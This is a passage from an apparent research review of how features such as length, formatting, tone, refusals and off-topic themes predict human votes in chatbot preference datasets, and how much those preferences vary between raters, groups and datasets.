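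The preference for jokes is less clear. Among the Reddit components, jokes and one-liners gained 3 points, but curt, dismissive quips lost 3. Only 12 of the 25 Reddit components reliably predicted the votes, so differences this small could be due to chance. The judge also looked for jokes that replaced substantive advice, so HH-RLHF workers who voted against them may have objected to the lack of advice rather than the humor.

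### Why datasets disagree

A dataset's weights depend on its prompts, how the competing answers were produced, and who voted and what instructions they were given. The five datasets differ in all three, so comparing two of them rarely shows which difference caused a reversal.

Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement about tone. A joke that someone would enjoy in a conversation about films may offend them in one of PRISM's conversations about abortion or religion. Prompts may also explain why follow-up questions have different effects. Replies without a follow-up question lost 9 points on Reddit, while answers with one lost 5 in PRISM. People asking strangers for advice often leave out something important, so a follow-up question may help them, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about immigration policy may just want an answer.

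The way answers are produced can change what a feature means. On Reddit, people wrote the answers, and a critical comment might warn the poster that a plan will go badly. In Community Alignment, where the model had to express diverse values, some answers criticized society in response to a practical question. Annotators who voted against those answers may have wanted practical help and might have welcomed a warning about their own plans.

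Confounding also depends on whether one model or several wrote the answers. Informality could predict winning on Chatbot Arena merely because the stronger chatbots are more informal, which cannot happen in a dataset where one model wrote every answer.

Instructions to annotators can reverse a preference, as HH-RLHF's red-teaming instructions probably did for refusals of harmful requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reproduces the instructions for Community Alignment, which told annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". An annotator following them has no reason to consider what would be best for other users.

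To isolate the effect of the voters, researchers can have different people judge the same pairs, as experts and crowdworkers did for MultiPref. Findeis and colleagues drew two sets of votes from each group and calculated the strength of each trait:

| Trait | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.16 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.17 |

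Experts and non-experts favored the same traits, and their preferences on verbosity were much closer to each other than to those of Chatbot Arena's voters. This suggests that the choice of prompts and answers affects the estimates more than expertise does. The evidence is not conclusive, because Chatbot Arena's volunteer voters may have different tastes from both groups.

Groups with similar average preferences can still disagree about individual answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of these pairs. The paper treats this rate as a minimum, because people are more likely to be unanimous about easy pairs.

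Some of these reversals could be due to chance. If crowdworkers and experts had identical tastes, and each person picked the generally preferred answer 80 per cent of the time, the two groups would still choose opposite winners in 11 per cent of the pairs where each group was unanimous. So the 9.2 per cent figure alone does not show that experts want something different. Both groups also ranked the six models in the same order, but this can happen when disagreements about individual pairs cancel out.

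Developers often combine several datasets to train one chatbot. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may then cancel out or change the chatbot in unexpected ways. A reward model is given the prompt, so it could learn that jokes suit some subjects better than others, but it usually isn't given the voters' instructions. If the same harmful request appears in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, the reward model may therefore be trained toward opposite preferences for the same prompt.

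### When a weight misleads outside its dataset

The 34-point penalty for mentioning sustainability in Community Alignment is an example of a weight that could do harm elsewhere. It roughly halves an answer's odds of winning against an otherwise equal one, and the feature occurs in 13 per cent of pairs.

Movva and colleagues published examples of how these answers strayed from the request. One user wanted ideas for stylish outfits for a formal event. The rejected answer said sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices and suggested renting or buying second-hand. A beginner asked for help building a website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of having one. A third user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the rejected answer cited concern about the climate, which is on topic, though few people would consider it a main cause.

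Other themes had a similar penalty. Answers gained 20 points when they did not emphasize community, 19 when they did not emphasize technology and 14 when they avoided an economic framing. They lost 25 points when they offered cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details. Here too, the annotators probably voted against themes that the user hadn't asked about, rather than disliking all of these subjects.

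Annotators sometimes liked sustainability when it was relevant. One said they chose an answer about a paella restaurant in Barcelona because the restaurant used locally sourced and sustainable ingredients.

A reward model trained on these votes might not learn this distinction. If someone asks how to reduce the carbon emissions of their wedding, any good answer will discuss sustainability, and a reward model that had learned to penalize that topic in general would score the answer too low. Training data with enough prompts about the environment could prevent this. Movva and colleagues suggest that developers look for such associations before training and then sample answers that guard against them.

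The estimate of −34 points can therefore be accurate for Community Alignment and still be a poor prediction for other prompts. More votes of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without making it a better prediction for those prompts.

### One question or a longer conversation

Compar:IA lets researchers compare kinds of conversation while keeping the website and voting procedure the same. Zilinskas and colleagues compared votes cast after one user message with votes cast after two or more (11.3 per cent of the total).

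They fitted one regression to all the votes but gave each feature an extra term for longer conversations. If γ is a feature's weight after one message, its weight after several is γ + δ. With only formatting in the regression, bold type had a γ of about 0.263, or 30 per cent higher win odds per standard deviation. Its δ was −0.191, which leaves a weight of 0.072, or 7 per cent. The next table shows the results with length and language included:

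| Feature | After one message | After several messages | Is the change significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +15.8% | +3.1% | Yes |
| Headings | +8.6% | +3.5% | Yes |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% | No |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% | No |

Bold type lost most of its association with winning, while the association for vocabulary variety barely changed. The researchers suggest that bold type and headings help voters navigate an answer when they know little else about the two models. In a longer conversation, voters also see how each model follows instructions, responds to corrections and remembers what came before.

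The data cannot show that a longer conversation makes people care less about formatting, because users decide whether to continue. Suppose half of all users judge answers by layout and vote immediately, while the other half care only about content and ask another question before voting. Bold type would then predict the early votes but not the later ones, even though nobody's taste had changed. Users may also vote early when one answer is clearly better and continue when it is hard to tell which is better.

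The way the researchers counted formatting may explain part of the drop. They added up the bold phrases in all of a model's answers until the vote, and a lead of ten bold phrases is much less conspicuous spread over five answers than in a single one. Vocabulary variety is an average, so it does not build up over several answers. The counting method cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers also added up emoji, and the weight of emoji rose from 2.4 to 6.0 per cent in the formatting-only regression.

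A difference in subject matter is a less likely cause, because the δ for bold type stayed at −0.191 when Zilinskas and colleagues let the formatting weights vary by topic. If their explanation is right, formatting should change more votes after one message than after several in a randomized experiment. Recording how long people spend on each answer and where they scroll could show whether formatting guides their attention.

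Earlier research supports their explanation only indirectly. The meta-analysis they cite did not find that the benefit of headings and emphasis depends on how much learners already know. This result doesn't contradict the explanation, because knowing a subject is different from having seen more of a conversation.

### Subjects and tasks

Bold type had a positive weight in all 14 subjects with at least 2,500 votes. When the regression included only formatting features, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with win odds that were higher by 15 per cent in education, the lowest estimate, and 64 per cent in politics and government, the highest. Law and health were also near the top, at 44 and 36 per cent. Some of these estimates come from small samples, and the confidence intervals for three subjects include zero, so the positive sign is more certain than the ranking of subjects.

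The type of task matters more for some other kinds of formatting. These weights also come from regressions with only formatting features:

| Task | Votes | Bold type | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%* | +6.4% |
| List or table | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.8%* |
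| Summarisation | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | +10.3% |

An asterisk means that the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. Code blocks helped in coding tasks and hurt in writing tasks, where there is usually no reason to use them. These averages by task suggest that voters like code blocks where they are useful, even though the weight of code blocks over all the votes is close to zero.

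Code blocks had their largest weight in translation, perhaps because they separate the translated text from the chatbot's comments and make it easier to copy. Bold type had a negative weight there, but its interval includes zero.

These results are exploratory. The keyword rules were unvalidated and left about a third of the prompts in a miscellaneous group. Zilinskas and colleagues also estimated 45 weights, one for each of five kinds of formatting in each of nine tasks. If formatting had no association with votes, about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero by chance. 17 did, so the pattern is real, but any one of the weaker results could be a coincidence.

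### Short answers, long answers and stronger models

Length has a larger weight among short answers (+44.6 per cent) than among longer ones (+6.3 per cent), so two datasets could produce very different weights for length if one had shorter answers, even if their voters had identical tastes. If voters respond to proportional differences in length, a measure like the one LMSYS uses might transfer better between datasets than a weight for each extra token.

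Zilinskas and colleagues also divided the models into three groups by their unadjusted ratings and looked at votes between models in the same group:

| Feature | Lowest-rated models | Middle group | Highest-rated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +20.3% | +12.2% | +13.5% |
| Headings | +10.5% | +1.0% | +13.7% |
| Lists | +13.8% | +8.8% | −5.4% |
| Votes | 32,439 | 13,691 | 15,928 |

Bold type had a positive weight in every group, with the largest among the lowest-rated models. Lists helped the lowest-rated models but slightly hurt the best ones. The best models may already use as many lists as readers want, so more would only add clutter. But the researchers give no margins of error for these estimates, and a model's group depends on the votes themselves. If a good model loses votes because of its plain formatting, it may end up in a lower group. Comparing groups therefore does not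 show how a model's ability changes the effect of its formatting.

The main French results seem stable over time. The available models and the users changed between October 2024 and July 2026, so the researchers recalculated the margins of error by resampling whole weeks of votes instead of single votes. The interval for bold type was 8.7 to 13.3 per cent, almost the same as before, and the one for vocabulary variety was 14.4 to 19.1 per cent.

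### Which signs are stable?

The table below combines these results with estimates for length, refusal, agreement and correctness from other studies. A plus means answers with more of the feature tend to win, a minus means they tend to lose, and 0 means the association is close to zero. The symbol ± means the sign depends on the kind of prompt or on how researchers measured the feature. A blank means there is no clear estimate. The signs describe associations, and the studies adjust for different variables.

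| Feature | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment | Reddit | Compar:IA | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, specific answer | + | + | + | + | + | | High |
| Greater length | + | | + | | | + | High for the sign, low for the size |
| Structured formatting | + | | ± | + | | + | Fairly high, but depends on the task |
| Varied vocabulary | | | | | | + | High within one arena, untested elsewhere |
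| Factual correctness | + | + | + | | | | Fairly high for the sign, but LLM judges supplied the labels |
| Agreement with the user | + | + | | 0 | | | Moderate |
| Confident wording | + | + | ± | 0 | + | | Moderate; depends on the subject |
| Refusal | − | ± | − | | | | Low; depends on the request and the instructions |
| Informal tone | + | − | − | | + | | Low |
| Flippant jokes | + | − | − | | + | | Low |
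| Critical stance | | | | − | + | | Low |

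## Do different raters reward different features?

Raters differ most over formatting and length. In Community Alignment, most annotators prefer lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent prefer paragraphs. Such differences have so far had little practical use. In PRISM, the most helpful information about a participant improved predictions of their choices by only 0.13 percentage points.

A pooled weight is an average, and very different groups of raters can produce the same one. Suppose answers with more bold type win 55 per cent of votes. Every rater might choose them 55 per cent of the time, or two thirds of raters might choose them 65 per cent of the time and the other third 35 per cent. Researchers can't tell these cases apart without knowing which votes came from the same person. Compar:IA's records don't show this, so its weight on bold type could reflect a mild taste that most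 voters share or a strong one that many oppose.

### A personal weight for each annotator

Community Alignment does identify its annotators, and many of them judged hundreds of answers. Movva and colleagues analysed their votes with a random-slopes model, which gives each annotator a personal weight for a feature and assumes that these weights are spread around a common mean:

personal weight = mean weight + personal deviation

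The deviations follow a bell curve, and their standard deviation, the spread, measures how much annotators disagree. A spread of zero would mean that all annotators have the same weight.

Estimated personal weights vary more than the true ones because chance affects each person's votes. After running a regression for each annotator, the researchers therefore removed the variation that chance would produce. For example, if the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.50 and chance alone would produce one of 0.27, the true standard deviation would be √(0.50² − 0.27²), or 0.42.

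| What the answer does | Mean weight | Spread | Annotators with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Writes prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Gives direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasizes sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
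| Avoids an economic framing | +0.07 | 0.08 | 19% |
| Emphasizes outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The last column is calculated from the mean and the spread. For paragraphs, the result is 19 per cent, close to the 18 per cent that Movva and colleagues report.

Annotators disagree far more about paragraphs than about any other feature. For the average annotator, a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of paragraphs lowers an answer's odds of winning by 31 per cent. For an annotator whose liking for paragraphs is one spread below average, it lowers the odds by 55 per cent, and for one whose liking is one spread above, it raises them by 5 per cent. Almost all annotators like direct suggestions, but they differ in how much.

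A large minority of annotators can go against the average preference without disagreeing strongly. About 39 per cent of annotators lean towards outdoor activities, while the average preference is slightly against them, but hardly anyone's vote depends on this feature.

The researchers split the annotators into two random halves and estimated the spreads separately for each half. The two resulting rankings of features had a correlation of 0.77, so the features that divide one group of people tend to divide another. This check used only annotators with at least 200 judgments, who may differ from people who vote on an arena once or twice.

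### Using the most divisive feature

Movva and colleagues then tested whether a personal weight for paragraphs would improve predictions. They first estimated weights for all features from annotators with fewer than 100 judgments. For each of the more active annotators, they then adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations. The personal weight started at the group average and moved away from it only as far as the evidence justified. They tested the predictions on the annotator's remaining conversations.

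This adjustment raised AUC by up to 1.1 per cent, with the largest gain at 16 conversations. Choosing conversations whose answers differed most clearly in layout helped when only a few were available.

The researchers chose formatting partly because personalising it carries little risk. Learning that someone prefers paragraphs can help a chatbot make its answers more pleasant to read, but if it learned their politics from their preference votes, it might start telling them only what they already believe.

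### Age, country, education, gender and politics

Community Alignment also records who the annotators are. For each feature, Movva and colleagues compared a regression with one weight for everyone and a regression with a separate weight for each demographic group. They list the features for which separate weights fitted the votes significantly better, after correcting for the number of features tested:

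| Annotators grouped by | Features whose weight differed between groups |
|---|---|
| Age | Paragraphs instead of lists |
| Country | Prose without an outline or template; traditional, cautious choices; gradual preparation before acting; sustainability; technology |
| Education | Paragraphs instead of lists; direct, practical suggestions; cultural or spiritual reflections; technology |
| Gender | Paragraphs instead of lists; personal well-being and relaxation |
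| Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections; sustainability; community; technology; food |

The paper gives only p-values for these comparisons, which show that the groups differ but not in which direction or by how much. For example, we can't tell whether older annotators like paragraphs more or less than younger ones. In a dataset this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

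Annotators probably voted against answers that mentioned sustainability mainly because those answers strayed from the request. But irrelevance should bother people of all political views, so the difference by politics may mean that some of the penalty reflects attitudes to the environment. Alternatively, people with different politics may have asked different questions, making sustainability off topic more often for some groups.

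The comparison by country is also limited because Movva and colleagues kept only English conversations. This excludes annotators who wrote in other languages, and the remaining annotators may not be typical of their countries.

### What people say they want

If people could accurately describe their preferences, there would be no need to estimate personal weights from votes. PRISM makes it possible to test whether they can, because its participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity before their first conversation. Chen and colleagues compared seven of these stated priorities with the ratings the same people later gave to answers.

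They matched each quality with a measurable feature of the text, such as numbers and names for factuality. People who rated a quality as more important should give more weight to the matching feature. On average, an importance rating one standard deviation higher went with a weight only 0.09 points higher on the 100-point slider. Chance alone would produce an average at least this far from zero about 30 per cent of the time (p = 0.30).

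This might mean that people don't know what they want, but the text measures also do a poor job of measuring the qualities they stand for. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced them with averages of how factual, safe or creative other participants had found each model's answers. They then checked whether people who cared about a quality favored the models that scored high on it.

People's stated priorities carry some specific information about which models they will like. The average association was 0.93 points, or 0.85 when the regression also included the text measures. It fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as safety with creativity.

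The association is still small for a 100-point slider, and it concerns whole models rather than features of an answer. People who say safety matters to them tend to rate the models that others consider safe a little higher, but we can't tell from this whether they respond to the models' warnings, their tone or something else.

More concrete statements predicted feature weights better. Participants could write comments after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues searched these for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. Someone who asked for shorter answers every time would have an estimated length weight about 6 points lower than someone who never did, enough to cancel out the average weight of 5.56 points.

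The association remained when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just explaining a rating they had already given. But requests in the same conversation had no clear association with that conversation's length weight. A person may ask for more detail because all four answers were too brief, and such a request would be weak evidence of how they chose between them.

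The search found requests for shorter answers from only 7 per cent of participants and for longer ones from 24 per cent. An independent check suggested that the search missed around four in five requests, so these figures are too low. The search also detected requests worded like "more concise" more easily than requests for further examples.

### Why real differences barely improve predictions

Chen and colleagues also fitted a random-slopes model to the PRISM ratings. People differed most in how they weighted length. The mean weight was 0.23 and the spread between people was 0.17, both in standard deviations of a person's own ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of participants prefer shorter answers when the other features are equal. People also differed, though less, in how they weighted refusal language, coherence, informational density, and lists and headings.

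These differences don't seem to come from what people asked about. Answer length matters more after a long prompt, so a person who always writes long prompts might appear to have an unusually strong preference for long answers. Adjusting for prompt length and the type of conversation left the spread at 0.17. A second method that makes fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that the spread is above zero, so the finding depends on the random-slopes model being roughly right.

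Despite this, the researchers could not reliably tell who liked long answers. They split each person's conversations into two halves, estimated the feature weights in each half, and found that the correlation between halves averaged only 0.02 across the features. This could mean that people have no stable tastes.

The explanation is that participants held only about six conversations each, so each half contained about three, and an estimate from three conversations is mostly noise. To check this, Chen and colleagues simulated participants with stable differences of the size they had found. The correlation between halves for length was still only 0.04. The data from all 1,396 participants are enough to show that people differ, but there is too little data on any one person to show how that person differs.

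By a rough calculation from the simulation, only about 8 per cent of the variation in length weights estimated from all six conversations would reflect real differences between people. If someone's estimated weight is 0.63, far above the average of 0.23, the best guess at their true weight is only about 0.26, which is 8 per cent of the way from the average to the estimate. It would take around 65 conversations per person for half of the variation to reflect real differences.

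This is why personal information did so little for predictions. Chen and colleagues started with a model that used the same weights for everyone and correctly predicted which of two answers a participant rated higher in 65.8 per cent of pairs. They then added different kinds of information about the participant:

| Change to the prediction model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
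|---|---|---|
| Add the person's written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add which models the person has liked | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to text measures | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with chatbots | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a more flexible model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

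A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one extra correct prediction in 770. The researchers tested twelve sources of information, so even the one gain whose interval is entirely above zero could be due to chance. The more flexible model, in which the effect of one feature can depend on another, gained over eight times as much, although it still applies the same rules to every rater.

Demographics made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns among the people it was trained on. Statistically significant differences between groups, like those in Community Alignment, may therefore do little to help predict an individual member's choices.

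Knowing a person's exact feature weights would often not change the prediction of which answer they prefer. For example, a person with a length weight of 0.40 and one with a weight of 0.10 would both prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers. In line with this, using personal feature weights slightly improved predictions of how high a rating would be, but not of which answer would be rated higher.

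Community Alignment gave a somewhat more encouraging result because its annotators made many more judgments and the researchers adjusted only the most divisive feature. The two gains aren't directly comparable because one is measured in AUC and the other in accuracy.

### Chatbots trained on one person's preferences

Predicting old ratings is an indirect test of personalisation. PRISM-X tested it directly, because one of its four chatbots had adapted to each participant's earlier ratings. Participants did not know which chatbot wrote which opening answer:

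| Chatbot | Chosen as best opening answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM preferences and adapted to the participant | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM preferences | 28.5% |
| Generic, with no PRISM training | 22.0% |
| Generic, with a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

Training on everyone's preferences accounts for most of the improvement over the generic chatbot. Between the two trained chatbots, the adapted one would win about 53 per cent of direct choices, an advantage of borderline statistical significance. Its ratings after a full conversation were 1.5 points higher, but participants were not significantly more likely to rank it first. The two chatbots' opening answers were about the same length, so length doesn't explain the difference.

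The written descriptions made the generic chatbot less popular. Kirk and colleagues found that this was largely because its answers became shorter, so the result doesn't mean people dislike personalised content.

Changing tastes are unlikely to be the main reason for the small gain, although the ratings used for training were two years old. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Inconsistent judgments may be a more important limit. Participants' ratings and rankings of the same conversations, made within minutes of each other, agreed on the favorite only 68.8 per cent of the time, so no amount of personal information would make their choices fully predictable.

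### When groups prefer different models

Some researchers compare groups by the models they prefer instead of the features they reward. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for reversals, which are pairs of models that two groups rank in opposite order. The Chatbot Arena votes they used contain no demographic information, so they grouped 37,109 votes by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese.

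The five most divided pairs of models had reported reversal rates of 42 to 47 per cent. The rate was highest for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. English-language voters preferred Opus, and voters in the other three languages preferred Gemini.

This rate is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. English accounted for 54 of the 86 votes on this pair, so if we pick two votes at random, the chance that exactly one is in English is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), or 46.7 per cent, which is the reversal rate the paper reports. The rate depends on how many votes each language has and which model its voters prefer, but not on how strongly they prefer it, so it would be the same if English-language voters preferred Opus by 51 to 49 or by 90 to 10.

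The pair also had only 5 votes in Chinese, 10 in Russian and 17 in Polish. Even if voters in every language were evenly split between two models, the English votes would favor one model and the votes in each of the other three languages would favor the other for about one pair in eight. The researchers compared 23 models, or 253 pairs, so chance alone could easily produce five examples like these.

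Khalaf and colleagues also chose a mix of models to suit the worst-served language group. On held-out votes, this mix raised the lowest win rate among the groups. That is better evidence of real differences between languages, although spreading the choice over several models also makes it less sensitive to chance.

HUMAINE, a dataset from the research-recruitment company Prolific, records voters' age, country, ethnicity and politics. Khalaf and colleagues analysed its votes on 15 models and describe the differences between ethnic and political groups as substantial. But 15 models make 105 pairs, and the smallest ethnic group cast only 1,392 votes, an average of about 13 per pair. Even if every ethnic group preferred model A to model B 55 per cent of the time, a group with 13 votes would favour B by chance more than a third of the time. The political groups are larger, but they include US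 Democrats and Republicans as well as British Labour supporters, so differences between them may reflect country as well as politics.

Even if two groups of raters really do rank two models in opposite orders, they don't necessarily reward different features. Gemini may write better Polish than Opus, in which case Polish and English speakers could have identical tastes and still prefer different models. Groups may also ask about different subjects.

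Groups can also disagree about a feature and still rank the models in the same order. Suppose one group likes lists (a weight of +0.2) and another dislikes them (−0.2). Model A uses more lists than model B, by one standard deviation, and has a lead of 0.3 for other reasons. Its total lead is 0.5 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so it wins 62 per cent of votes in the first and 52 per cent in the second. Because both groups rank A first, a search for reversed rankings would miss their disagreement about lists.

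To learn whether groups of raters reward different features, researchers would have to estimate feature weights separately for each group. SEAL Showdown records users' age, education and continent, so its data would allow this, but Scale AI reports the effects of length, formatting and loading time only for all users together. Those users have a median age of 31, and 89 per cent have a college degree, so the pooled effects mostly describe young, educated people. Estimating weights for individual users would be much harder, because about 60 per cent of them took part in three or fewer comparisons.
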